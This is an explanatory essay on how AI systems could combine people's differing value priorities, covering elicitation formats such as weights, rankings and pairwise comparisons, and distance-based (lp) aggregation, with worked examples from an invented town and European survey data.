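# Combining people's differing values into one system for AI: weights, rankings and pairwise comparisons

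## What a value system is and why an AI would need a shared one

Value system aggregation combines many people's priorities into one set that a group, or a machine acting for the group, can use to make decisions. It draws on social choice theory, the mathematical study of how groups turn individual preferences into collective decisions, and on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act according to human values. Safety, freedom and fairness matter to nearly everyone. In *Decentralized Value Systems Agreements*, Hernández-Sánchez, Criado and colleagues (2026) observe that members of a society probably share a set of values but differ in how much importance they give each one and what they think it requires. These differences matter when an action serves one value at the expense of another, as when a curfew or speed limit restricts freedom to improve safety.

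An assistant that works for one person can follow that person's priorities, but a system that decides something for a whole city has to follow a single set, which someone has to choose. In participatory budgeting, for example, residents propose ways to spend a fixed sum of public money and vote on them, and the winning proposals affect everyone. Paris runs one of the best-known schemes, yet only 137,622 people, about 6.5% of residents, voted in 2023, according to *Finding Our Moral Values* (Abia Alonso, Serramia and Alonso, 2025). Low turnout also tends to favour wealthier citizens. The paper suggests correcting for this by giving the software that allocates the money a model of the whole population's values to use alongside the votes.

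*Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) covers a higher-stakes case, the allocation of donor hearts. Its method elicits a set of weights from each stakeholder and uses the average as the objective for the allocation policy. Each heart goes to one patient, so the stakeholders cannot each have their own policy.

The need for a single answer is less obvious with language models. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) surveys work that tries to preserve disagreement instead of averaging it away, and uses the example of whether a city should expand its car-free streets. A chatbot could lay out the range of views. It could argue from a priority that the user names, such as access for people with limited mobility. Or its answers could match the shares of opinion in the population, say 50%, 30% and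 20%. All three are sensible for a chatbot, but the city still has to close the streets to cars or leave them open. Wu and Bodhwani accept that merging people's judgements is useful when a system must choose an action, but they object that developers often do it by default, and that one broadly acceptable answer hides how many people wanted something else.

### How the question entered AI alignment

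Researchers who work on aggregation usually take their statement of the problem from the philosopher Gabriel (2020). In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel asked how anyone could decide which principles to build into AI when people hold competing ideas of what is good. Gabriel started from what John Rawls called the "fact of reasonable pluralism", that people hold contrasting but reasonable beliefs about value, which evidence and argument are unlikely to reconcile. So even a designer who had found the true moral theory could not convince everyone else, and building it into a powerful technology would mean imposing it on them. Gabriel concluded that we should look for a fair way to choose principles, whether or not anyone knows the true ones.

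Gabriel considered three ways to choose shared principles for AI and found difficulties with all of them. Designers could use principles that people already endorse for different reasons, with human rights the leading candidate. But the most widely supported rights are mostly prohibitions, which give little help in setting priorities. Designers could also ask what principles people would choose behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own beliefs or place in society. The answer seems to depend on what kind of AI the principles would govern, which was unclear in 2020. Finally, designers could combine individual views using social choice theory. Gabriel pointed to people's inconsistent preferences and to the "impossibility theorems", which prove that every rule for combining individual rankings violates at least one condition that seems mild.

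Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Pluralistic Value Alignment*, used social choice anyway. They treated the problem as one of optimisation, in which the goal is to find the value system closest to everyone's under a chosen measure of distance (ℓp aggregation). This is a narrower task than Gabriel's. It yields a consensus once somebody has decided whose values to include and what to measure, which are among the questions Gabriel thought social choice could not settle.

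### The parts of a value system

Before anyone can merge value systems, they need a definition precise enough to compute with. In a 2024 paper, Lera-Leri, Liscio and colleagues (2024), in *Aggregating value systems for decision support*, list four things that a value system must contain:

- a set of values V that are relevant to the decision;
- a set of actions A to choose from (policies, routes, treatments);
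- for each value v and action a, a judgement j(v, a), which here is a number from -1 to 1 for how far the action demotes or promotes the value;
- the person's priorities among the values.

Suppose the priorities take the form of value weights, meaning non-negative numbers w(v) that sum to one. Then person i's score for an action is the sum, over all the values, of weight times judgement:

sᵢ(a) = Σᵥ wᵢ(v) · jᵢ(v, a)

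The person favours the action with the highest score. This formula is a modelling choice. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2025) treats a value system as an ordering of the options, which any function that reproduces the ordering can represent. The paper uses a weighted sum because it is simple and easy to interpret. However, the weights depend on the units used. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a person whose score is 2x + y, where x and y measure how well an option serves two values. Changing the units of x would change the 2 even if the person's preferences stayed the same, so the 2 alone doesn't show how important the first value is to them.

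Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues describe four friends who are choosing between a private car and car sharing, with power, tradition and safety as their values and judgements that run from 1 (worst) to 7 (best). One friend likes the control that a private car gives, so he rates it 6 for power and car sharing 2. He is used to carpooling and thinks he drives badly, so on both tradition and safety he gives the private car 3 and car sharing 5. If the three values counted equally, the options would tie at an average of 4. His weights are 0.2 for power, 0.2 for tradition and 0.6 for safety, which gives:

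- private car: 0.2 × 6 + 0.2 × 3 + 0.6 × 3 = 3.6
- car sharing: 0.2 × 2 + 0.2 × 5 + 0.6 × 5 = 4.4

So he prefers to share, and his priorities alone decide it, but that isn't true of all four friends. One of them rates the private car 7 on every value and another rates it 1, so changing the weights could not make them agree. People can disagree about what a value means in practice as well as how much it counts. Lera-Leri and colleagues give the example of funerals, where black clothes show respect in Western cultures and many Asian cultures favour white.

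Some definitions also include a judgement for not acting. Abia Alonso and colleagues give the example of a traffic accident where, under the value of benevolence, helping has a judgement of +1 and failing to help has a judgement of -1. The two numbers need not be equal and opposite, since a person may admire a generous act without blaming anyone who doesn't do it.

### From individual people to a consensus

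People don't have a ready-made table of their judgements and weights, so researchers have to construct one. Liscio, Lera-Leri and colleagues (2023), in *Value Inference in Sociotechnical Systems*, call this process value inference and divide it into three steps. Identification finds the values relevant to the context, estimation determines how each person prioritises them, and aggregation derives a consensus from the individual priorities.

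Lera-Leri and colleagues analyse a 2020 consultation on energy policy in the Dutch municipality of Súdwest-Fryslân, which is a clear example of the first two steps. Each participant divided 100 points among six policy options and wrote a reason for every option they gave points to. For identification, the designers read these reasons and picked out the five values people mentioned most: cost-effectiveness, nature and landscape, leadership, cooperation, and self-determination.

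To estimate how a participant ranks the values, the researchers use a table of ones and zeros that marks which values are relevant to which option. They start with the same table for everyone and adjust it using each participant's written reasons. If a participant supports energy storage for the sake of cooperation, and the table does not connect the two, the entry changes from 0 to 1. A value's importance is the total number of points the participant gave to the options where that value is relevant. In the paper's example, a participant gives 30, 40, 10 and 20 points to the first four options and nothing to the others. Cost-effectiveness is relevant to all four and scores 100. Nature and landscape scores 90, leadership and cooperation score 80 each, and self-determination scores 70. The researchers then sort the scores into a ranking and break the tie in favour of cooperation if the participant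 mentioned it in writing and did not mention leadership. The ranking does not record the size of the gaps between scores, so cost-effectiveness and nature, which differ by ten points, are one place apart, as are cooperation and leadership, which tied.

Liscio and colleagues warn that questionnaires asking people directly for their priorities often produce incomplete and hypothetical answers that do not match real behaviour. Priorities also shift with context, and a person who generally puts freedom above safety may reverse the order in a pandemic. But behaviour is hard to interpret too, because people seldom spell out the values behind their choices. So Liscio and colleagues want people to check the results, and they imagine a citizen called Amber whose estimated value system looks very different from the society's. The list of values may have left out something she cares about, the software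 may have misread her behaviour, or the aggregation may be at fault, and the researchers would have to return to a different step in each case.

*Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the three steps also omit "value learning", which means working out from human examples how well a given decision serves a given value. Value learning produces the table of judgements in the definition above, so a method that estimates only weights has to get that table from somewhere else.

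Formally, aggregation is a function that takes the value systems of n people and returns a single consensus value system, which may not match any of theirs. Social choice theory has long studied rules for merging preferences, but Abia Alonso and colleagues argue that these do not carry over directly. The standard rules treat each option as a unit with no inner parts, whereas a value system contains judgements that may also need merging. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025) describes the choice of aggregation method as a value-laden decision, since different methods may benefit different stakeholders.

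### Three ways to state priorities

An invented town of five citizens can show how much the rule and the input matter when everything else is fixed. The citizens care about the same three values, agree on every judgement, and have equal influence weights in the aggregation. They differ only in their priorities.

| | Safety | Freedom | Fairness | Order |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three citizens | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.30 | safety, freedom, fairness |
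| Two citizens | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.15 | freedom, fairness, safety |

The value weights in the table are cardinal input, meaning they show how strongly a citizen holds each value as well as the order of the values. Three of the citizens come close to an even split, while the other two give freedom sixteen times the weight of safety. Because the weights must add up to one, nobody can call everything very important, and a citizen who wants more weight on freedom must take it from something else. Exact weights are hard to give, though, since few people could say whether their weight on safety is 0.36 or 0.33.

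A ranking, as in the last column, is ordinal input, meaning it gives only the order of the values. Liscio and colleagues note that researchers typically represent value systems this way. A ranking is easier to give than a set of weights, but it contains much less information. A citizen with weights of 0.90, 0.07 and 0.03 would give the same ranking as the three citizens who are nearly indifferent.

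Pairwise comparisons take two items at a time. With yes-or-no answers they are ordinal, and the town splits 3 to 2 for safety over freedom, 3 to 2 for safety over fairness, and 5 to 0 for freedom over fairness. Answers graded from 0 to 1, with 0.5 for indifference, make them cardinal. Lera-Leri and colleagues give the example of someone who prefers environmental protection to economic development with a grade of 0.75. The three citizens who prefer safety might grade safety over freedom slightly above 0.5, and the other two might grade it close to 0. The items can also be concrete options instead of values. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues compare train journeys, coding each comparison as 1, 0 or 0.5, and people probably find such questions easier than abstract ones about freedom and safety. A person's comparisons may be inconsistent, however. Someone can prefer safety to freedom, freedom to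 fairness, and fairness to safety, and no ranking or set of weights reproduces that.

### A mild majority and a strong minority

Suppose the town is considering street cameras, and all five citizens judge that cameras promote safety (0.8), demote freedom (-0.6) and do not affect fairness (0). For each of the three citizens, the score is 0.36 × 0.8 - 0.34 × 0.6 = 0.084, which is slightly in favour. For each of the other two, it is 0.05 × 0.8 - 0.80 × 0.6 = -0.44, which is firmly against.

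Three of the town's five people rank safety first, and the other two rank freedom first. If each person counts equally, that seems like a good reason for the town's consensus to put safety first. But the three put safety only 0.02 above freedom, while the other two put freedom 0.75 above safety. By their own numbers, the majority would lose very little if the consensus put freedom first, whereas putting safety first would go against nearly everything the minority cares about. This argument for freedom assumes that people reported their numbers honestly and that 0.75 means the same thing for different people, and a defender of the majority can question both assumptions. It also depends on the town having collected the numbers, because rankings alone wouldn't show how little the order mattered to the three.

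## How people's priorities are recorded, and what a weight means

The citizens of the invented town came with exact value weights. Real people have to produce their priorities in answer to somebody's question, and the form of the question affects what they answer. Besides pairwise comparisons, researchers mostly use these formats:

| Format | What people do | What the researcher records | What goes missing |
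| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rating | Score each value separately, say from "not at all important" to "extremely important" | A score for each value, with ties allowed | Priorities, if someone scores everything high |
| Ranking | Put all the values in order | Each value's position | The gaps between positions, and usually ties |
| Best-worst choice | Pick the most and least important value from each of several short lists | How often each value comes out best or worst | How much the person cares about the values overall |
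| Dividing 100 points | Share a fixed budget among values or options | Shares that add up to 100 | Also the overall level of concern |
| Inference | Choose between concrete options and explain why | An estimated ranking or set of weights | Values that people hold but don't mention |

Ratings are quick to give. The European Social Survey's Human Values Scale, based on Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic values, describes people who care about various things and asks respondents how much each person is like them. GESIS, a German social science institute that documents the scale, lists six possible answers, beginning with "very much like me". The psychologist Milton Rokeach preferred rankings. The Rokeach Value Survey asks people to order two lists of eighteen values, one of life goals and one of ways of behaving.

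### What changes when people rank instead of rate

In 1980 the General Social Survey, a national survey of American adults, compared the two formats in an experiment. It asked a random part of the sample to rate thirteen qualities in a child, such as honesty, obedience and curiosity, on a five-point scale of importance. The rest picked the three most desirable qualities and the best of those, then the three least important and the least important of those, which sorted the thirteen into five levels. *The Measurement of Values for Children*, an early version of Alwin and Krosnick's 1985 article *The measurement of values in surveys*, compares 655 parents who ranked the qualities with 318 who rated them.

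As groups, the two sets of parents put the qualities in nearly the same order. The rank correlation between the average rankings and the average ratings was 0.966, where 1 would mean an identical order. Honesty came first in both. But the ratings were closer together, with the top and bottom qualities 0.93 points apart on average, compared with 2.28 points for the rankings.

The results from the two formats differed much more for individuals. Sociologists had long placed parents on a line from valuing self-direction (curiosity, good judgement) to valuing conformity (obedience, good manners). The rankings fitted that picture fairly well, but in the ratings, parents who valued self-direction more also tended to value conformity more, with a correlation of 0.68. Education, occupation, income, race and religion together explained 44% of the variation in parents' positions on the line in the rankings,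 and 27% in the ratings.

Krosnick and Alwin (1988), in *A test of the form-resistant correlation hypothesis*, attributed the difference between results from ratings and rankings to people who avoid hard choices by rating every quality as highly and equally desirable. They used a sample of 466 adults from the same survey and removed the people who barely distinguished between the qualities. The results from ratings then resembled those from rankings, and they concluded that ranking may be the better method.

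I would not go quite that far on this evidence.

A parent who gives honesty and obedience the same top mark may be avoiding the choice, or may value them equally, much as three of the town's citizens hold their values nearly equal. In a ranking, both kinds of parent must put one value first, so the results don't show which kind a parent is.

Rankings also build in some opposition between values. As with 100 points or value weights, the positions add up to a fixed total, so one value can rise only if another falls. If n values all vary equally from person to person, the average correlation between two of them must be -1/(n - 1). That is only -0.08 for thirteen qualities, but -0.5 for three values. If supporters of freedom give less weight to safety in data like the town's, the fixed total may be the only reason.

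Studies using Rokeach's lists also give mixed results. According to the review in *The Measurement of Values for Children*, rankings were slightly more stable over time, but ratings predicted other measures somewhat better, and ranking took about three times as long. Maio, Roese and colleagues (1996) argued in *Rankings, ratings and the measurement of values* that ratings are more valid. Hollen, in a thesis on the stability of value rankings, found them reliable enough to tell groups apart but too unreliable for correlations. So a researcher who wants only a population's average order of priorities can probably use either format. The choice matters more for aggregation methods that use each person's value system, because they depend on the individual answers.

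With best-worst choices, people never have to order a long list, but they can't call everything important either. *Testing and Extending Schwartz Refined Value Theory Using a Best–Worst Scaling Approach* reports three studies, with 784, 439 and 383 participants, that measured Schwartz's nineteen values and a new one, animal welfare, in this way. The answers matched the structure the theory predicts, and the third study confirmed that they were reliable when people took the test again. Comparing values two at a time has similar advantages. In a survey experiment on the values of liberal democracy, *Scaled Paired Comparisons as an Alternative to Ratings and Rankings* (2025) found that paired comparisons took longer than ratings but gave more reliable measures.

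### Inferring priorities from choices and reasons

Researchers can also infer people's values from their choices instead of asking about those values directly. This is difficult because different values can lead to the same behaviour and a single act may reflect several values at once, as Tzeng and Dignum (2025) point out in *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values*.

The Dutch energy consultation, in which residents divided 100 points among six policy options, shows how much estimates of people's priorities can depend on the method used. *Estimating Value Preferences in a Hybrid Participatory System* (Siebert, Liscio and colleagues, 2022) compares several methods using the answers of the consultation's 1,376 participants. The method that used only the points ranked cost-effectiveness first, or tied for first, for every participant, because that value was relevant to all six options.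 That method ranked leadership last on average. Leadership came first when the researchers instead counted how often people mentioned each value in their written reasons.

Siebert and colleagues give the written reasons priority over the points. They follow the philosopher Samuel Scheffler, who holds that someone who values a thing will treat it as a reason when deciding what to do. Suppose a resident gives 60 points to having the municipality take charge, and writes about leadership, and gives 40 to letting residents act for themselves, and writes about self-determination. The starting table marks all five values as relevant to both options, so the points alone produce a five-way tie at 100. The combined method then works as follows:

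- The two reasons conflict, since each favours a value that the other leaves out. The method therefore cuts the link between self-determination and the first option, and between leadership and the second. Leadership now scores 60 and self-determination 40, while the three values that the resident never mentioned still score 100.
- Wherever an unmentioned value outranks a mentioned one, the method cuts the unmentioned value's link to that option. The three unmentioned values drop to 0.
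- If any ties remain, values that the resident mentioned go above values that they didn't.

The result is leadership, then self-determination, then everything else. The first step alone did slightly worse than the points alone, and the example suggests why, since that step leaves the two values the resident wrote about at the bottom. The second step fixes this by assuming that residents don't care about values they didn't mention. A resident who cares about cost but thinks it too obvious to write down therefore gets a score of zero for it. The final output is a ranking, so it doesn't keep the 60 and the 40 either.

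To test the methods, the researchers had two evaluators read participants' choices and reasons and judge which of two values mattered more to each person. Where the evaluators agreed, the combined method matched their judgment 3.31 times as often as the points alone did. But the evaluators agreed on only 45% of the comparisons they both made (122 of 269). The researchers had picked pairs of values on which their methods diverged, which probably made the task harder and the gap between methods larger than for pairs in general. They also didn't ask the participants, who might have disagreed with both evaluators.

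### The case for weights

In a master's thesis, Abia Alonso (2025) argues that no format is ideal but that weights are easier to interpret than rankings or pairwise comparisons, both as inputs and as a consensus. Weights show how much each value contributes to a decision. For example, one of the three citizens who mildly favour street cameras has weights of 0.36 for safety, 0.34 for freedom and 0.30 for fairness. The citizen's score of 0.084 is the sum of +0.288 from safety, -0.204 from freedom and 0 from fairness, so safety outweighed freedom. The ranking "safety, freedom, fairness" can't be broken down this way. Abia Alonso adds that rankings can misrepresent which actions a person would prefer because they don't record how strong the person's preferences are.

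The same breakdown shows the weak point in the argument. Fairness has a weight of 0.30 but contributes nothing, because cameras don't affect it. A value's contribution is its weight multiplied by a judgement, so the weight alone doesn't determine the contribution.

### The same person with different weights

Suppose the town's officials decide to use smaller numbers for safety and halve every judgement about it, so that cameras get 0.4 instead of 0.8. Nobody has changed their mind about cameras. With the old weights, however, the citizen's score becomes:

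0.36 × 0.4 - 0.34 × 0.6 = -0.06

A citizen who was slightly in favour now appears to be against. To restore the old decisions, the weight on safety has to double relative to the others, from 0.36 : 0.34 : 0.30 to 0.72 : 0.34 : 0.30. These add up to 1.36, and dividing by that total gives weights of about 0.53, 0.25 and 0.22. The score is then:

0.53 × 0.4 - 0.25 × 0.6 ≈ 0.062

This score is the original 0.084 divided by 1.36. Every other action's score shrinks by the same factor, so the citizen still ranks the actions in the same order. Safety weights of 0.36 and 0.53 therefore describe the same preferences, and neither is more correct.

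Abia Alonso fixes all judgements between -1 and 1 and assumes everyone shares them. That helps only if people also know what the ends of the scale stand for. A judgement of 1 for safety could mean the safest policy imaginable or the safest one on offer, and the right weight is different in each case.

Rankings of values have the same problem, although it is harder to see. If the officials halve the judgements for freedom instead, the equivalent weights are about 0.27 for safety, 0.51 for freedom and 0.22 for fairness, and the citizen's top value changes from safety to freedom. Comparisons between concrete options avoid this problem, because someone who prefers cameras to no cameras does so whatever scale the officials use. They are easier to interpret than weights in that respect, but they give no direct information about values.

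A weight can also measure how many people care about a value, rather than how much they care. To demonstrate the aggregation methods, Abia Alonso built weights for 36 countries from the European Values Study. Denmark's weight for religiousness is 0.12, half the share of Danes who consider religion important in their lives. The shares are halved so that a country's four weights sum to one. A country where everyone cares a little about religion could therefore get a very different weight from one where a few people are devout, even if religion counted equally in both overall. Abia Alonso presents the exercise as a proof of concept and warns that the survey doesn't match the thesis's definition of values.

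How the list divides values also affects the weight they get. Where people understand security in two ways, Abia Alonso recommends treating it as two values, private security and collective security. If both receive the judgements that security had, their weights must add up to the old weight for decisions to stay the same. But someone who spreads weight evenly over three values gives security a third, and after the split they would give the two kinds of security half between them. Splitting a value can also remove it from the list. Siebert and colleagues kept only values with at least 250 mentions, and "nature and landscape" had 433. If they had counted nature and landscape separately, and the mentions had divided about equally, both would have been dropped.

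### Do people adjust their weights to the scale?

Decision analysts, who help people structure difficult choices, often stretch each scale so that the worst available option scores 0 and the best scores 10. The weights then have to reflect how far apart the options are. *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis* (Monat, 2009) gives the example of a buyer who is choosing between cars that cost $15,900, $16,000 and $16,100, and who gives price a weight of 0.7 and fuel economy, performance and style 0.1 each. With these weights, the cheapest car scores 7.0 out of 10 and the most expensive, which is better on everything else, scores 3.0. A weight of 0.7 may be reasonable when prices vary by $8,000, but here they vary by $200. The correct adjustment cuts the weight on price to about 0.18, and the most expensive car then wins easily.

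Experiments show that people adjust their weights too little when the range of an attribute changes. *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* (Fischer, 1995) compared three ways of asking for weights. In the first, people say directly how important each attribute is. In the second, swing weighting, they say how important it is to improve each attribute from the worst to the best level on offer. In the third, the trade-off method, they compare options until they find two that they like equally. For example, if a citizen thinks a gain of 0.3 in safety is as good as a gain of 0.6 in freedom, safety must have twice the weight.

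Researchers score the adjustment on an index where 0 means people ignore the range and 1 means they adjust fully. Monat reports that Fischer's direct weights scored 0.12, swing weights 0.62, and trade-off weights between 0.63 and 0.78. Von Nitzsch and Weber, in *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements*, also found that people adjust less than the theory requires, with an average score of 0.34. *An investigation of the range sensitivity of attribute weight* found that weights from the analytic hierarchy process, which derives them from pairwise comparisons, respond less to the range than swing or trade-off weights do.

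Monat also describes six experiments by Beattie and Baron, five of which found no adjustment. The exception used invented scales for leadership and interpersonal skills, which participants couldn't relate to anything they knew. Perhaps people have a general sense of how much price or safety matters, and rely on the range they are shown only when they lack one. If so, a person who gives safety a weight of 0.36 is probably expressing a general attitude, and a designer who multiplies that weight by a table of judgements is using it for something the person never considered.

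Different methods also give different weights. *Comparison of Weighting Judgments in Multiattribute Utility Measurement* had 200 people weight the attributes of possible nuclear waste sites using four methods. Swing weighting and direct statements of the ratios between weights agreed fairly well. A third method, which asked people to put a price on each attribute, was the outlier, but its weights came closest to those from managers at the Department of Energy. The study counts this in the pricing method's favour, but agreement with managers is weak evidence that a method has captured a participant's own priorities. The trade-off method, which responds best to the range, was the least consistent of the four.

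Small changes within a single method also affect the weights. Sun, Kroesen and Rezaei (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in the Tradeoff Procedure Within Multi-Attribute Value Theory*, had 336 people make trade-offs about apartments. The same people gave significantly different weights depending on whether the comparisons were built around their most or their least important attribute. Using both kinds of comparison reduced the bias.

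### Swing weighting

Swing weighting is the standard reply to the problem of scale, because it puts the scale into the question. Suppose the town has several plans for safer streets. Their judgements run from 0.2 to 0.8 for safety, from -0.6 to 0 for freedom, and from -0.1 to 0.1 for fairness. An interviewer would then take a citizen through these steps:

1. Imagine a plan with the worst level of everything: 0.2 for safety, -0.6 for freedom and -0.1 for fairness.
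2. Choose the one value that you would most like to raise to its best level. The citizen chooses safety, and that improvement gets 100 points.
3. Score the other improvements against it. The citizen gives 90 to freedom and 10 to fairness.
4. Divide by the total of 200, which gives weights of 0.50, 0.45 and 0.05.

These weights apply to judgements rescaled so that the worst level is 0 and the best is 1. If the safest plan is no longer available and the best remaining judgement for safety is 0.5, the improvement in safety from worst to best is half as large and should get 50 points. With the other ranges unchanged, the weights become 0.33, 0.60 and 0.07. The citizen's priorities are the same, but freedom now has the largest weight because the plans differ less on safety.

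Swing weights make Abia Alonso's claim much more defensible. A weight of 0.50 now means that going from the least safe plan to the safest is worth slightly more to this citizen than going from the least free to the most free. That is more informative than a ranking if the range is reported with the number and the citizen took the range into account. Fischer's results suggest that people do this only partly. Sun and colleagues also describe earlier work by Rezaei in which swing weighting overweighted the less important attributes and underweighted the more important ones.

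Monat thinks swing weighting makes people reason in an unnatural way. In one experiment, 42 people compared three cars whose prices differed by at most $200, using both swing weights and ordinary importance weights. For the importance weights, they set the ends of the price and fuel economy scales themselves, by naming figures they considered excellent and very poor. Swing weights led six people to prefer the cheapest car to one that cost $100 more and was slightly better on fuel economy and style. Importance weights led nobody to that preference, and 67% of participants preferred using them. Monat counts the six as errors, but preferring to save $100 isn't obviously a mistake, and Monat designed the experiment around a case where swing weighting was likely to do badly.

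Swing weighting needs a worst and a best level for each value. A town comparing a few plans can supply these, but an interviewer has no range to ask about when nobody has defined the possible actions in advance, as with AI systems in open-ended settings. This is also when Abia Alonso recommends merging weights directly. Monat's alternative has a clear advantage here because it lets people set their own scales, but they set them very differently. The car price that Monat's participants considered very poor ranged from $22,000 to $60,000, so two people with the same weight on price could place quite different values on saving $1,000.

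## Merging value weights by minimising distance

A town that has collected people's value weights needs a way to merge them, even though the weights depend on the question and the scale used. ℓp aggregation treats each person's weights as a point in space and looks for the point closest to everyone's. The number p, which runs from 1 to infinity, determines what "closest" means. A low p keeps the total distance small, while a high p keeps the largest distances small. In the invented town of five citizens, p alone determines whether the consensus puts safety or freedom first.

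### The distance function

The method grew out of research on committees. In *Distance-based consensus methods* (1999), González-Pachón and Romero looked for the ranking that differs least from those of several committees, measured by either the total difference or the largest one. In *The design of socially optimal decisions in a consensus scenario* (2011), they used pairwise comparisons to find compromises between a majority and a minority. In *Bentham, Marx and Rawls ethical principles* (2016), they argued that three ethical principles are special cases of a single distance formula.

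For value weights, the formula is:

U = ( Σᵢ Σᵥ kᵢ · |wᵢ(v) − c(v)|ᵖ )^(1/p)

Here wᵢ(v) is person i's weight for value v, c(v) is the consensus weight, and kᵢ is the person's influence weight. To score a proposed consensus:

1. Take the gap between each person's weight and the consensus weight, for every value.
2. Raise each gap to the power p and multiply it by the person's influence weight.
3. Add everything up and take the pth root.

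The best consensus is the one with the lowest score. When p is 1, a gap of 0.4 counts as much as four gaps of 0.1. When p is 2, it counts as much as sixteen, and when p is 3, as much as sixty-four.

In 2022, Lera-Leri and colleagues showed that this is a regression problem. Ordinary regression fits a line to data points. Here, each person's value system is a data point, and the regression fits a single set of numbers to all of them. This mainly helps with computation, because González-Pachón and Romero's technique could handle only p = 1 and p = ∞, while regression algorithms work for the values in between. The algorithm that Lera-Leri and colleagues use starts from a guess, gives each data point an extra weight that depends on its distance from the guess, takes the weighted mean, and repeats until the answer settles. They run the procedure twice, once to merge people's judgements about actions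 and once to merge their priorities.

### Median, mean and midpoint

The formula adds up a separate term for each value, so the consensus weight for freedom doesn't depend on anyone's weights for safety or fairness. Three of the town's citizens give freedom a weight of 0.34 and two give it 0.80.

With p = 1, the best consensus is the one with the smallest total distance from the citizens. Moving it up from 0.34 to 0.35 brings it 0.01 closer to two citizens and takes it 0.01 further from three, so the total rises. Moving it down also raises the total, so 0.34 is the best answer. In any group, moving the consensus towards the side with more people reduces the total until neither side has a majority, which happens at the median.

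With p = 2, the goal is the smallest total of squared distances. This total is lowest where the gaps on either side add up to the same amount:

3 × (c − 0.34) = 2 × (0.80 − c)

The solution is c = 0.524, the mean. With p = ∞, only the largest gap counts, so the consensus is 0.57, halfway between the lowest and highest weights, regardless of how many people are at either end.

For any other p above 1, the two sides of the equation above become 3 × (c − 0.34)^(p−1) and 2 × (0.80 − c)^(p−1). The table gives the full consensus for four values of p, along with the total distance to the five citizens and the largest single gap.

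| p | Safety | Freedom | Fairness | Total distance | Largest gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (median) | 0.360 | 0.340 | 0.300 | 1.84 | 0.46 |
| 2 (mean) | 0.236 | 0.524 | 0.240 | 2.21 | 0.28 |
| 3 | 0.221 | 0.547 | 0.233 | 2.25 | 0.25 |
| ∞ (midpoint) | 0.205 | 0.570 | 0.225 | 2.30 | 0.23 |

At p = 1, the merged weights are exactly the majority's. They would be the same if the other two citizens had given freedom 0.50 or 0.95 instead of 0.80. The mean and the midpoint both put freedom first by a wide margin. Most of the change happens just above p = 1, and safety stays first only while p is below about 1.11. A designer who moves from p = 1 to p = 2, thinking it a small change, would therefore reverse the town's priorities.

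The town's results add up to one at every p because its citizens hold only two different sets of weights. With more than two sets, the total can differ from one. Suppose three people give the same three values weights of (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), (0.1, 0.6, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.1, 0.6). The median for each value is 0.3, for a total of 0.9, and the midpoint is 0.35, for a total of 1.05. Only the mean is certain to give weights that add up to one. With any other p, the designer has to either rescale the result or restrict the search to weights that add up to one, and these two methods can give different consensus weights.

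### Religiosity and permissiveness in 34 countries

Lera-Leri and colleagues applied the method to 34 countries from the European Values Study, a large survey, with religiosity and permissiveness as the two values. A country's preference for religiosity is the share of its people who say religion is important in their lives, from 0.22 in Czechia to 0.94 in Georgia, and its preference for permissiveness is the remaining share. With only two values, these figures behave like value weights. They also merge judgements about divorce and about adoption by same-sex couples, taking the judgements for religiosity from religious respondents' opinions and those for permissiveness from everyone else's. This is a crude way to measure what a value requires, and Lera-Leri and colleagues present the case as an illustration of the method, not as a finding about Europe.

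The table shows the consensus preference for religiosity, including two rows from the extended version that Lera-Leri and colleagues published in 2024. Religiosity comes first when the figure is above 0.5.

| p | Every country has equal influence | Influence follows population |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.504 | 0.444 |
| 2 | 0.535 | 0.495 |
| 3 | 0.548 | 0.521 |
| ∞ | 0.580 | 0.580 |

With equal influence, the data don't determine whether religiosity or permissiveness comes first at p = 1. Religiosity seems to win at every p, although the paper calls its lead at p = 1 barely noticeable. In the paper's country table, 17 countries are below 0.5 and 17 are above it, and the two in the middle are Lithuania at 0.48 and Russia at 0.51. Moving the consensus anywhere between these two values brings it closer to 17 countries and further from the other 17 by the same amount, so the total distance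 doesn't change. This makes 0.49, which puts permissiveness first, as good an answer as 0.504.

The result also depends on which countries took part. It would be 0.51 without Lithuania and 0.48 without Russia. A tie-breaking rule could select one answer, but the order of Europe's values would then depend on a mathematical convention. For example, taking the limit as p falls towards 1 gives roughly 0.51, which favours religiosity. The merged judgements are not unique either. For adoption under religiosity, every number from −0.41 to −0.27 is equally good at p = 1, and the paper reports −0.288.

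Influence weights matter as much as p here. When influence follows population, the p = 1 consensus drops by 0.06, which is more than the change from p = 1 to p = 3 with equal influence. Lera-Leri and colleagues attribute the drop to large countries such as Germany, France and Great Britain, which all lean towards permissiveness. Influence weights also change the judgements. With equal influence at p = 1, adoption by same-sex couples demotes both values (−0.288 for religiosity and −0.054 for permissiveness), but with influence by population it promotes both (0.007 and 0.187).

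The population-weighted mean is the easiest figure in the table to interpret. Each country's figure is the share of its people who say religion is important, so the weighted mean is the share across all 34 countries combined, 49.5%. The median of 0.444 is harder to describe. It lies between the figures for Austria and Hungary, roughly where the cumulative population reaches half the total when countries are ordered from least to most religious. This calculation assigns everyone in a country the same value, such as 0.36 for every German.

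### What p = ∞ leaves out

At p = ∞, the consensus depends only on the two most extreme countries, Czechia and Georgia. It is 0.58, the midpoint of their values of 0.22 and 0.94, and the other 32 countries' values could change to anything in between without affecting it.

Influence weights also stop mattering as p grows, which is why the two columns of the table end at the same number. The influence weight k is outside the power p in the formula, so taking the pth root turns it into k^(1/p). A country with an influence weight of 0.01 has a factor of 0.1 at p = 2, 0.63 at p = 10 and 0.955 at p = 100. In the limit, the factor is 1 for every country with any influence.

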